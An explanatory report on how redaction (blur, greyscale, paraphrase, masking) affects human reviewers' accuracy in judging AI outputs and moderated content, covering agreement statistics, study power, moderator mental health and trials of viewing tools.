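# Can human reviewers judge AI outputs accurately from redacted evidence?

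## What redacted review is and how its accuracy is measured

Redacted review means judging an item, such as a chatbot's answer or an uploaded photo, from a version with part of it removed, obscured, reworded or summarised. This version is called the redacted evidence, and the unaltered item is called the original.

Suppose a chatbot's operator forbids it from giving dosage advice without referring the user to a doctor or pharmacist. A reviewer is checking a logged conversation for violations, but software has hidden everything the user wrote to protect them. The reviewer can see only the chatbot's reply: "Yes, that amount is fine. Start in the morning and see how it goes." This violates the rule if the user asked about doubling a heart medicine, but not if they asked about plant food. The reviewer has to judge the reply without being able to tell which question the user asked.

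Safety reviewers often see more than this. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) includes a benchmark that tests whether models give in to attempts to get around their safeguards. Annotators scored only the model's response, but they read the request with it because they needed that context to understand the response.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often hidden context would change the verdict. It uses real ChatGPT health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model scored 5,657 of them twice, the second time with a profile of what the same user had disclosed in earlier conversations. About one in four of the conversations that looked low-risk without the profile became high-risk with it. Advice to fast or lift heavy weights, for example, is harmless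 for most healthy adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a surgical history. Between 6% and 10% of the conversations that had looked high-risk were no longer rated high-risk with the profile. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), the source of the scoring rubric, had already reported such a gap for invented users, widest for the most vulnerable. The one-in-four figure doesn't estimate how often human reviewers would misjudge redacted evidence, because the judge was a language model and saw the last five exchanges even without the profile.

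### Why people redact, and what they take out

One reason to redact material is to protect the reviewer's health. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of 100,000 people who moderate content commercially, some of whom suffer lasting distress from what they see. Another reason is to protect the privacy of the people in the material, who rarely agreed to have strangers read it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a script that removed names and email addresses on each donor's own computer before upload. *Toward Safer Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Dang, Riedl and Lease, 2018) lists several systems that give crowdworkers only an obscured version of someone's private material. A third reason is confidentiality, since a company may want an outside check on its model without handing over its code, its internal instructions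 to the model or its customers' information.

The reason for redaction affects accuracy because it largely determines what is removed. Redaction for privacy removes names and addresses, which often don't affect whether an item breaks a rule. Redaction to protect the reviewer's health removes gore or abuse, which may well be the violation itself. Redaction for confidentiality tends to remove background, such as the system's instructions.

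| Form | What the reviewer gets | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | The picture with fine detail smoothed away | Small objects, injuries, writing in the image |
| Greyscale | The picture without colour | Blood that is hard to tell from mud or paint |
| Paraphrase | The same message in other, usually milder, words | The slur or the threat, and the tone |
| Masked names | The text with placeholders for people and places | Whether the target is a public figure, a child or the writer |
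| Missing context | One message without what came before it | The question that the message answers |
| Excerpt | A passage of text or a few seconds of video | Everything outside the cut |
| Summary | A shorter account by a person or a model | Whatever the summariser left out, with no visible gap |

Some of these forms exist for reasons other than protection. According to *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), platforms commonly use software to find the part of a video that might break a rule, so that the reviewer need not watch all of it. This saves time, but if the software picks the wrong part, the reviewer will unknowingly approve a video that breaks the rule. Evidence can also be lost by accident. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed a researcher whose crowdworkers were to rate the clarity of websites' terms of service.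 Stripping the web code from the pages made them easier to read but risked losing bold type, font size and colour, which all affect clarity.

Masking can remove text that isn't personal data. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) deals with tutoring transcripts in which earlier masking had done this. In a maths lesson, a number can look like personal data when it is only part of the exercise. A language model filled the gaps with plausible substitutes, and researchers checked its work. Even correct masking can make a model's answers worse. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a model answered the same requests with and without personal details, and a judge model preferred the answer to the unmasked request in 78% of 50 cases, where 50% would have meant no difference. This suggests that placeholders remove context a model needs to answer well, but a reviewer who only has to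 spot a violation may not need the same context.

### Fixed redaction and reveal on demand

Reviewers cannot undo fixed redaction, but reveal on demand lets them lift some or all of it. Dang and colleagues asked how little of an image a moderator could see and still identify it as objectionable. They planned an experiment with six conditions that covered both kinds of redaction. Workers would see images with no blur, moderate blur, heavy blur, or heavy blur that they could reduce in one of three ways: clicking on a region to reveal it, hovering over a region to clear it temporarily, or dragging a slider to weaken the blur across the whole image.

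Accuracy figures from these two designs mean different things. With reveal on demand, a moderator who hovers over the suspicious corner of every picture is judging the original of that corner, so a high score is weak evidence of how well people can judge blurred pictures. It may also be weak evidence of protection, if the moderator ends up seeing the worst of the picture anyway. Results for reveal on demand therefore need to include how often, and how far, reviewers lifted the redaction. Escalation is a half-way arrangement in which the first reviewer works from fixed redaction and passes doubtful items to someone who sees the original, so it helps only with items that look doubtful when redacted.

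A judge can also lack evidence when nobody has redacted anything. An AI system may produce a proof, a large body of code or a summary of a thousand documents that the person responsible has neither the time nor the knowledge to check fully. Scalable oversight is research on methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Its experiments often imitate the problem by withholding something from the judge, such as the text that a question is about, while letting the judge's AI advisers read it. This information asymmetry puts the judge in much the same position as a reviewer with a redacted file, although the judge, unlike the reviewer, can usually question one or two advisers who have seen the missing material.

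### Scoring a reviewer

A study needs a right answer to determine whether a reviewer got something wrong. Harvey and colleagues point out that the true value is often unknown or contested, so researchers use stand-ins, such as "gold" labels from experts. This report calls the stand-in a reference label, meaning the answer that a study scores judgments against, usually set by people who saw the original. Online platforms do something similar when auditors check moderators' decisions against the written policy. However, Yang, Smart and Theron (2023) warn in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* that human auditors do not always judge alike. If the auditors work from the same redacted version as the moderators, they can also miss errors caused by the redaction.

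Three measures follow from the reference label:

- Accuracy is the share of all judgments that match it.
- Recall is the share of truly violating items that the reviewer catches.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of rule-abiding items that the reviewer wrongly flags.

Accuracy on redacted evidence should be compared with accuracy on the originals, because reviewers disagree even when they see everything. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of real-time risk warnings for chatbot users, an independent annotator reviewed 100 conversations that the researchers had also labelled. The annotator's verdicts on whole conversations matched theirs 71% of the time, but the annotator picked exactly the same categories of problem in only 45% of conversations. If reviewers match the reference label 71% of the time on originals and 65% of the time on redacted versions, redaction accounts for only six of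 the 35 points by which they fall short of perfect agreement.

Recall is hard to measure because someone has to recheck the items that the reviewer passed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella audited their machine judge by sampling 100 conversations per country. One of them read the sample and found a concrete fault in all 128 conversations that the judge had called high-risk. This is good evidence that the flags were sound, but, as they acknowledge, the audit doesn't measure how many risky replies the judge missed. Misses are the errors one would expect redaction to cause.

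Many studies have no reference labels, or only a few, and report inter-rater agreement, which is how often reviewers give the same label. Raw agreement flatters everyone when one label is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case in which 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to the other. Two people who label at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 of the items, or about 90.5%. Kappa corrects for this:

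kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives the example of two obstetricians who read 20 fetal heart traces and agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so they would be expected to agree by chance on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of the traces. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69.

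### One hundred items, twelve of them hidden

Now take an invented batch of 100 chatbot replies, of which 20 break a rule. In 12 of those 20 the redaction covers the very thing that makes the reply a violation. Two reviewers work separately from the redacted versions. Both pass the 12, which look harmless, and both judge the other 88 correctly. Each of them produces this record:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
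|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Keeps to the rule | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The reviewers agree on every item, so kappa is 1, and they raise no false alarms. Accuracy is (8 + 80) / 100 = 88%, which many managers would accept, but recall is 8 / 20 = 40%.

The 88% is only 8 points higher than the 80% a reviewer would score by passing every reply without opening the files. Accuracy also depends heavily on how rare violations are. If the same 20 violations were among 1,000 replies, with the same 12 hidden, accuracy would rise to 98.8% while recall stayed at 40%.

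Kappa fails in a different way, because it compares the two reviewers only with each other. Adding a third and a fourth reviewer would not help, because they would all see the same redacted evidence. Where no expert labels exist, studies commonly use the majority verdict as the reference label, according to Harvey and colleagues. If the study does this, the 12 missed violations count as correct passes, and both accuracy and recall come out at 100%.

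Agreement can fall as accuracy rises, so a manager who watched only kappa could prefer reviewers who missed more. Suppose the two reviewers find something odd about those 12 replies, and each flags half of them at random. On average, recall rises to 70% and accuracy to 94%, but the reviewers now disagree on six replies and kappa drops to about 0.75. Real reviewers who flag on suspicion would also flag some replies wrongly, so the gain would be smaller.

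Artstein and Poesio (2008) noted that two observers may "share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong." In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalysed the ratings that five crowdworkers and three experts gave 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Each crowdworker's scores correlated fairly well with those of the other four (about 0.62), but the crowd's average score had almost no correlation with the experts' (0.01 to 0.07). The study did not involve redaction, and Narayanan says the data do not prove either panel right. But the two panels cannot both have been measuring the same quality, and this could not be seen from the agreement within each panel.

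The 12 replies are an example of what Harvey and colleagues call impossibility, where the data do not contain enough information to settle the label. They distinguish it from ambiguity, where the instructions are unclear, and from error, where the annotator did not follow them. Retraining helps with error and better guidelines help with ambiguity, but neither can restore a masked message. They also cite research in which managers treated widespread disagreement as bad work and refused to pay for it, when the task itself was more likely at fault. In the invented batch, the reviewers never disagree, so managers would not have even that sign of a problem.

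### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

The obvious test is to give some reviewers the originals and others the redacted versions, and compare the scores. A difference that is not statistically significant does not show that redaction has no effect on scores. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, and in a small study hardly any result is surprising. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* explains that cutting the number of participants makes a non-significant result more likely without making the two groups more alike.

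*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) gives the example of a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding veins. The trial enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had shown that it needed 1,800, and it had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that the investigators thought worthwhile. The investigators concluded that the treatments worked equally well, but their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

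The same arithmetic applies to redaction. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 violations in original outputs, and other reviewers catch 35 of 50 in a different set that has been redacted. The drop in recall from 80% to 70% is not statistically significant (p is about 0.25). But the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 7-point gain to a 27-point loss, so the study cannot rule out that redaction makes reviewers miss a third of the violations they would otherwise catch.

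Halsey (2025) reports in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that about half of research papers make this mistake, and recommends equivalence testing as one remedy. The researcher decides beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, and claims equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval falls wholly inside that margin. With a margin of 5 points, 50 violations per version are far too few. Even if both groups had caught exactly 80%, the interval would extend 13 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points either way takes about 350 violating items per version. If one item in five breaks the rule, that means about 1,750 items per version, because only violating items count toward recall. Using the same items in both versions can reduce the number, provided that different people judge each version, because a reviewer who has read the original already knows what the grey bars cover.

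## What working reviewers report, and a trial on live review queues

Hiding part of an image to protect the reviewer is worth some loss of accuracy only if the original harms the reviewer and the altered version does less harm. In 2021 Steiger and colleagues found that no scientific study had measured how many content moderators had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include unwanted memories of a traumatic event, constant alertness, and persistent fear or anger. Their closest figures were for people exposed to other people's trauma in general, of whom 7.8% have lifelong symptoms and 3.6% meet the full criteria for PTSD over a 12-month period. Journalists' interviews suggested that moderators fare much worse, but moderators with symptoms may be the most likely to talk to a journalist.

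Psychiatrists accept that pictures seen at work can cause PTSD. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, note that the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual counts exposure through electronic media if it is part of the job, and that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid $52 million to settle with moderators who had developed PTSD. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe one such patient at a Barcelona hospital. The settlement and the case report show that the illness occurs, but only surveys can suggest how common it is.

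### Surveys and clinical interviews

Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, surveyed 167 moderators online, most of them in Europe. About 53% reported distress at a clinical level, and moderators who saw distressing content more often reported more distress. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) found similar results among 160 moderators recruited from a technology company's own pool, which eases the concern that only unhappy moderators answer an open call. Both surveys used a ten-question distress scale and a seven-question well-being scale, which can detect general psychological problems but cannot diagnose PTSD or depression.

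Distress was higher still in Africa. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries with the same two scales, and 55% had severe or moderate-to-severe distress. The figure was 78% for people who had moderated for Meta and 47% for TikTok. However, all 49 Meta moderators had left the job. The researchers did not approach current ones, who worked at a secret site and might have faced scrutiny for taking part. Of the 78 TikTok moderators, 44 were still working. Former moderators were more distressed than current ones across the sample, so the gap between the platforms may be partly because more of the Meta moderators had left.

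Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret the former moderators' distress as a sign of lasting harm. It may be, but some moderators may have left because they were already unwell. The recruitment method could also have raised the figures. The researchers advertised in online groups for African moderators when moderators in the region had founded a union and were suing the platforms. People with bad experiences have more reason to join such groups and to answer a survey about mental health.

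The best-known clinical figure also comes from this region. Abdelkadir and colleagues quote a December 2024 *Guardian* article, which said that more than 140 Facebook moderators had been diagnosed with severe PTSD, according to a medical report in Kenya. A diagnosis is stronger evidence than a questionnaire score, but this count doesn't give the rate of PTSD among moderators, and people who undergo a psychiatric evaluation are unlikely to be a random sample of the workforce.

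Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, used both questionnaires and interviews, and the two gave very different answers. They first surveyed 166 moderators, recruiting in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On standard questionnaires 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5% above the one for depression. (The paper also gives 47.8% for PTSD, but that is the share among the 90 people who reported a qualifying trauma.)

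They then recruited 19 moderators around Seattle and compared them with 26 data labelers and technology support workers, whose jobs did not involve content they expected to be distressing. Five of the 19 moderators had probable PTSD according to the questionnaire, but trained clinical interviewers found it in one, so the estimate depends heavily on the instrument. The interviews don't show that PTSD is rare among moderators, because one case in 19 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 26%. The questionnaire covers trauma from any part of a person's life, which may be why 15% of the comparison group also scored above the cut-off, although only one of the 26 had encountered anything at work that might count as traumatic.

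In the interviews, the groups did differ on mood disorders. Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26 others. Gauthier and colleagues report a relative risk of 8.22, but this estimate is based on only three cases. At a follow-up three months later, the groups no longer differed on depression. Eleven of the moderators had a history of major depression, compared with seven in the other group. The researchers did not assess anyone before they started the job, so they cannot tell whether moderation made people depressed or whether people prone to depression were more likely to become moderators.

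*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers*, a 2025 systematic review, covers 143 papers that validated psychological measures in related occupations. It concludes that researchers cannot yet measure reviewers' mental health well enough to inform diagnoses or to judge whether a change at work has helped. This weakens any claim that blur or greyscale protects reviewers, because a trial of either tool needs a sound measure of harm.

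The most reassuring evidence comes from an employer. TaskUs, an outsourcing company, interviewed 34 of its own moderators in the Philippines and the United States and surveyed 166 support staff. Everyone agreed that severe content caused distress, particularly early on, but the moderators said they adapted and did not report significant negative effects. The company credits its wellness programme. It also sells moderation, and employees may not speak freely about their health to researchers on the same payroll. (Two of the five authors of the 2021 review by Steiger and colleagues also worked there, though that review is far from complacent about the risks.)

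### How much of the harm comes from the material

Redaction can reduce only the harm that comes from seeing the material. If a moderator is mainly worn down by quotas and low pay, greying the pictures will do little to help, and may make things worse if it slows them down.

The evidence is split on whether more exposure to distressing content is linked to more distress. Spence and colleagues found more distress among people who saw such content more often, but Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between symptoms and daily hours of exposure. The strongest predictor in their data was a habit of negative thinking (one of their examples is "I feel like I am up against the world"), followed by general stress and coping through avoidance. A poor workplace culture also predicted depression. However, their participants typically spent two or three hours a day on distressing content, and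 few spent much more than four, perhaps because employers capped it. With so little variation in hours, the study would have had difficulty detecting an effect of exposure. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that a stronger relationship could appear at longer hours.

Moderators often complain about things other than graphic content. Those whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed spoke of expired work permits, poor pay and a toxic atmosphere. At TaskUs, most moderators reportedly found abrupt changes of procedure more overwhelming than graphic content. Some even preferred graphic content, because the rules for it are clear and the decision is quick. They had more trouble with bullying, politics and attacks on religion, where the guidelines are less detailed and each item needs more thought. If that holds elsewhere, the items that most need redaction to protect reviewers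 may be among the easiest to judge, so redaction would reduce accuracy less than one might fear. But these moderators were describing unredacted content, and a beheading that is obvious in full colour may not be obvious under heavy blur.

Redaction might reduce one symptom, unwanted memories of work material, because an image with less in it might leave a weaker memory. The 166 moderators whom Gauthier and colleagues surveyed had an average of 13 such memories in two weeks, and those who found their worst memory more distressing tended to have higher PTSD and depression scores. Gauthier and colleagues suggest testing changes to the format of images, limits on hours, and the order in which items arrive.

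### People who label, rate and attack AI models

Some of the same workforce now checks AI. According to Abdelkadir and colleagues, OpenAI sent descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence to the outsourcing company Sama, whose Kenyan staff labelled them for ChatGPT's safety screening. *The Repost* (2026), from the Australian university RMIT, quotes someone who tested safety guardrails for Meta and spent "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile". EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, describes data labellers who get no psychological support and face demanding or impossible performance targets.

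These accounts describe what the work is like but contain no rates of illness. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) deals with red-teamers, who attack a model to find out where its safeguards fail. They play a malicious user, document the harmful output, and start again, often under a confidentiality agreement that limits whom they can talk to. The paper compares this work with commercial moderation and discusses which of the moderators' ways of coping might also help red-teamers. The comparison is reasonable, but its evidence of harm comes from moderators.

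The data labelers in the Seattle study are the closest we have to a measured group. Their comparison group, in which 31% scored above the cut-off for depression, also included customer-service workers, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that customer service is itself stressful. Labelling may affect people even when the material is mild. Steiger and colleagues cite an older report from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language data for research, that intensive work on ordinary news articles gave some annotators nightmares.

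Redaction would help people who rate finished outputs more than it would help red-teamers. Raters are in much the same position as moderators, because software could blur a generated image or soften a generated text before they see it. Red-teamers write half of the conversation themselves. The tester at Meta who pretended to be suicidal would still know what he had typed, and he needs to read the model's replies properly to know what to try next.

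### Which viewing tools platforms offer

Laboratory work gave platforms some reason to alter images. Steiger and colleagues describe experiments by De Cesarei and Codispoti in which 40 university students found blurred or shrunken pictures less vivid and less arousing, and blurring also weakened the skin's electrical response to emotional pictures. In another experiment, by Bekhtereva and Müller, unpleasant background images distracted people for longer when they were in colour than when they were in greyscale.

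Microsoft's video moderation tool has offered black-and-white viewing and adjustable blur since at least January 2019. In May 2019, Facebook gave its moderators settings to blur pictures and video and mute the sound, and moderators could sometimes decide from the accompanying text alone. A psychologist at Facebook argued that just having these settings helps, because it gives people control over what they see. Meta still lets its reviewers blur content and remove the colour, according to RMIT.

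It is unclear how many moderators can use such tools. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) cite an unpublished 2026 survey of moderators by Takarangi and colleagues, but only to say that access varies, and they give no percentage. They add that Meta has published little about how or when its reviewers use the settings. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* suggests that moderators cannot count on having the tools. Of the 206 moderators the union surveyed, 80.7% said their employer needed to do more for their mental health. The union asks technology companies to use blurring, greyscale and excerpts to limit what moderators see.

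Moderators have also complained that the tools get in the way of accurate work. Lewitzka and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but it fits what the job involves. Steiger and colleagues quote a description of moderators who have to pause a video, rewind it and zoom in to see what is really happening, and blur would make that harder.

Time pressure makes this worse. According to Spence and DeMarco, moderators typically take 10 to 30 seconds per decision and sometimes make thousands of decisions in a shift. Chatterjee watched moderators at work through screen-sharing and found that they commonly chose whichever decision took the least time (University of Queensland, 2025). On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. The same habit could undermine viewing tools. If colour is the default and greyscale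 takes a click, busy moderators may never click, and so go without the protection. If blur is the default and a clear view takes an extra movement, they may decide without looking, which would make their decisions less accurate.

Methods that leave the content unaltered have not worked well either. McDonough and colleagues asked half of 202 online participants to imagine a thick pane of bulletproof glass in front of each disturbing image, a technique that guides for journalists recommend. The technique had no detectable effect on anxiety, mood or unwanted memories. They also describe an experiment in which experienced moderators saw pictures of baby animals during their breaks and became more stressed, and a three-month resilience programme that did not change burnout.

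### Greyscale and blur on Google's live queues

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested greyscale and blurring with moderators doing their ordinary work at Google, where both researchers also worked. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks and then altered ones for two weeks. One group of 76 saw greyscale images, and another group of 37 saw blurred ones. In both groups, moving the mouse over an image restored the original.

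The researchers measured review quality, the average time per item and mood. They measured mood with the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, in which people rate how strongly they feel ten pleasant states, such as "excited", and ten unpleasant ones, such as "scared". Each half is scored from 10 to 50.

| | Greyscale: normal viewing | Greyscale: altered | Blur: normal viewing | Blur: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
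| Reviewers | 76 | 76 | 37 | 37 |
| Accuracy | 86.13% | 87.79% | 91.50% | 91.19% |
| Positive affect | 24.1 | 28.7 | 30.35 | 22.84 |

Neither change in accuracy was statistically significant. Greyscale raised positive affect by 4.6 points, and reviewers using it took 1.55 minutes per item instead of 1.88. Blur lowered positive affect by 7.5 points. Reviewers found it irritating, and 78% said they were unlikely to keep using it. Negative affect did not change significantly in either group.

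Reviewers were in a better mood with greyscale, and their accuracy did not measurably fall. The trial has a large advantage over any simulation because it followed real reviewers working through real queues for a month. Greyscale may explain the result, but the design leaves several other explanations open.

No control group kept seeing normal images during the second fortnight, so the effect of the tool can't be separated from anything else that changed between the two periods, such as a milder run of content, a new guideline or the end of a busy season. The altered images also always came second. People tend to get quicker at a task with practice, which could account for some of the 20 seconds saved per item. A better trial would have given half the reviewers the altered images first, or had some reviewers see normal images throughout.

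Before anyone altered the images, the blur group was also 5 points more accurate than the greyscale group and 6 points higher on positive affect. They may have worked on different queues or at different sites. Subtracting one group's result from the other's is therefore not a fair comparison of greyscale with blur. The greyscale group started lower and rose, while the blur group started higher and fell, as one would expect if both were drifting back toward a common average. Drift can't explain all of the change, because the average starting score across all 113 reviewers was about 26 and both groups moved well past it in opposite directions. But it could account for a little under half of the gain with greyscale and somewhat more than half of the loss with blur.

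Lewitzka and colleagues, whose own simulation found no benefit from either alteration, suspect that expectations influenced the results. Google's reviewers had just spent two weeks with the unaltered images and could guess that the new version was supposed to be easier on them. People who expect to feel better often say that they do. This is a fair objection to the greyscale result but a weaker one for blur, where the same expectation should have raised the scores and they fell sharply. Blur evidently annoyed the reviewers enough to outweigh any expectation that it would help.

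### What the trial says about protection and accuracy

Even if greyscale caused the whole improvement, the improvement was in positive affect, whereas moderators in the surveys describe anxiety, depression and unwanted memories. The negative half of the mood scale is closer to those problems, and it didn't change significantly. The trial could have missed a small benefit. By a standard calculation, a before-and-after comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about a third of a standard deviation with 76 people, or nearly half a standard deviation with 37. The trial therefore doesn't show whether greyscale prevents any of the harm it is meant to prevent, and two weeks would be a short time to find out anyway.

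The time saved could also expose reviewers to more disturbing images. A reviewer gets through about 32 items an hour at 1.88 minutes each, and about 39 at the greyscale time of 1.55 minutes. If shifts stay the same length and the queue never runs out, a reviewer using greyscale would see about a fifth more disturbing images a day, though each would be somewhat less vivid. Whether reviewers are better off depends on how the employer uses the time saved.

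The changes in accuracy were small, but they don't rule out a real loss. If the change under blur varied across reviewers with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average change would run from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 1.4. In a queue where one item in 20 breaks the rules, a 2-point loss made up entirely of missed violations would mean that reviewers missed an additional 40% of all violations.

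Reviewers could lift the blur by hovering, and may have done so for most of the images that mattered, so the 91.19% figure does not measure their accuracy under a fixed blur. This is less of a problem for greyscale, because reviewers can still recognise most violations without colour and have less reason to hover.

The pace of work also limits how far the result carries over. Google's reviewers spent nearly two minutes per item, several times the 10 to 30 seconds that Spence and DeMarco describe as typical, so they had time to hover over an item to undo the blur. Moderators who decide in 15 seconds might not, and a reversible blur could then affect them much as a fixed one would. For AI outputs, the trial bears most directly on generated images and video. It tested nothing comparable for text, where the harm lies in what the words mean and there is no equivalent of removing the colour.

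Later papers have misreported the blur result in both directions. In Google's trial, reviewers could remove the blur by hovering, and their accuracy went from 91.50% to 91.19%. In their review, Steiger and colleagues mention the hovering, but a paragraph later they contrast the trial's "static blurring" with a later, interactive kind that reduced the emotional impact without compromising accuracy or speed. This suggests that Google's blur was fixed and made reviewers less accurate. The misunderstanding may come from the trial's abstract, which says that a full blur "can be challenging to reviewers" without explaining that the challenge was to their mood and their willingness to use it.

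Other papers overstate how well blur worked. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *HateBuffer* that greyscale and blur led to more positive emotional responses in the trial with no loss of performance, and they cite this as one reason to soften hateful text in a similar way. Lewitzka and colleagues say in their discussion that both alterations raised positive affect, although their introduction correctly reports that blur lowered it.

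## Simulated moderation with blurred, grey and paraphrased content

Google's trial could not separate the effect of greyscale from everything else that changed over the month. Researchers running a simulation can isolate that effect by randomly assigning people to see original or altered versions, but simulations are less realistic. Most participants in the experiments below had never worked as moderators, and nearly all of them worked for about an hour at most, on material that an ethics committee had approved.

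### Six ways to show an image

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) ran the six-condition experiment that Dang and colleagues had planned. They used the blurring software from *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (Dang, Riedl and Lease, 2018), which nobody had yet tested on workers. They collected pornographic, violent and harmless pictures, some realistic and some cartoons, and discarded ambiguous ones. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each sorted nine pictures into "sex and nudity", "graphic content", "safe" or "other".

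Each worker used one of the six interfaces. The strong blur averaged each point of the picture with its neighbours across twice the distance used for the medium blur. Workers with a slider, click or hover control started with the strong blur.

| Interface | Accuracy compared with no blur | Workers who said the job would drain them emotionally |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | −11.5 points | 30% |
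| Fixed strong blur | −26.9 points | 19% |
| Slider | −4.5 points | 36% |
| Click | −1.6 points | 51% |
| Hover | +0.4 points | 18% |

The differences for slider, click and hover were not statistically significant, and no interface significantly changed the time taken. Das and colleagues say that the losses under fixed blur are consistent with the Google trial, but the blur in that trial wasn't fixed.

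Accuracy here means choosing the exact category, so a worker who mistook a bloody scene for a sexual one made an error, even though a moderator would remove both. Das and colleagues don't report recall, so the 26.9 points could be mainly missed violations, false alarms, or confusion between two kinds of violation. These errors have very different consequences for a platform.

The choice of pictures probably overstates how well people can judge blurred images. Viewers can often recognise a naked body from its outline, whereas the decision on a borderline picture may depend on whether a wound is visible or how old someone looks. The workers also applied their own views of what Facebook should allow rather than a detailed policy, so they never had to look for the small features that policies often mention.

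The groups were also small. The exhaustion percentages that Das and colleagues published are consistent with groups of 30 to 38 people. If workers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points, groups of that size would give a margin of error of about 6 points either side of hover's 0.4-point gain. Hover clearly beats strong fixed blur, but the experiment can't rule out that it reduces accuracy.

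The evidence on wellbeing is weaker. Hover significantly reduced exhaustion and the slider significantly raised positive mood, but neither did both. No interface significantly changed comfort, negative mood or the balance of good and bad feelings during the task. With five blurred interfaces and about seven measures of wellbeing, one or two significant results would be unsurprising even if blur had no effect. The exhaustion questions also asked workers who had seen only nine pictures, three of them harmless, to predict how a whole job would feel, for instance whether they would "feel used up at the end of the work day".

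Workers using the click interface, who had to click repeatedly to see enough of the picture, were about as accurate as those with no blur, but more of them expected the job to drain them. If that pattern is real, a poorly designed protective tool could be worse for reviewers than no tool.

### Video in blur, greyscale and cartoon

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, paid 280 crowd workers to watch ten short clips of car crashes and report the weather, the location and the number of cars involved in each. Of the seven groups of 40, one saw the original clips, and three saw them blurred, in greyscale and redrawn frame by frame as a cartoon, respectively. The other three saw the original clips along with motivational text, motivational videos, or pleasant footage, such as landscapes and baby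 animals.

| Version | Correct answers out of 30 | Negative emotions that rose, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.4 | 6 |
| Greyscale | 21.1 | 6 |
| Blur | 18.0 | 5 |
| Cartoon | 13.2 | 0 |
| Original, with pleasant clips in between | 21.1 | 1 |

Lee and colleagues report no significance test for accuracy, but their standard deviations are enough to calculate confidence intervals. Blur lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 23), and the cartoon version lowered it by 31 points (24 to 38). Greyscale lowered it by 4 points, but the interval runs from a 4-point gain to a 13-point loss, so greyscale may be harmless or may reduce accuracy nearly as much as blur.

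Park and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that blur and greyscale kept accuracy comparable to the original. For blur, that is wrong.

These figures measure lost detail better than missed violations, because nobody asked the workers whether a clip broke a rule. A person who can't count the cars may still recognise a crash. But moderators sometimes need to know details such as where an accident happened or how many people were involved.

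None of the ten negative emotions rose significantly in the cartoon group, but the analysis makes this less convincing as evidence of strong protection. Lee and colleagues tested each group separately for a change from before to after, then compared the number of significant changes. An emotion can rise by nearly the same amount in two groups and pass the threshold in only one, so directly comparing the changes between groups would have been more convincing. Lee and colleagues also counted changes at the ordinary 5% level, although they had set a stricter one to allow for testing 20 emotions.

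People who saw the cartoon versions answered 13 of 30 questions correctly, so they may also have been calm because they couldn't follow what was happening. A three-day follow-up suggests otherwise, though it had only three people in each group. Those who saw cartoon versions averaged 45.7 correct answers out of 60, against 44.7 for those who saw originals. Lee and colleagues suggest that these participants tried harder because experimenters supervised them, but also report that participants could do the tasks at any time and from anywhere.

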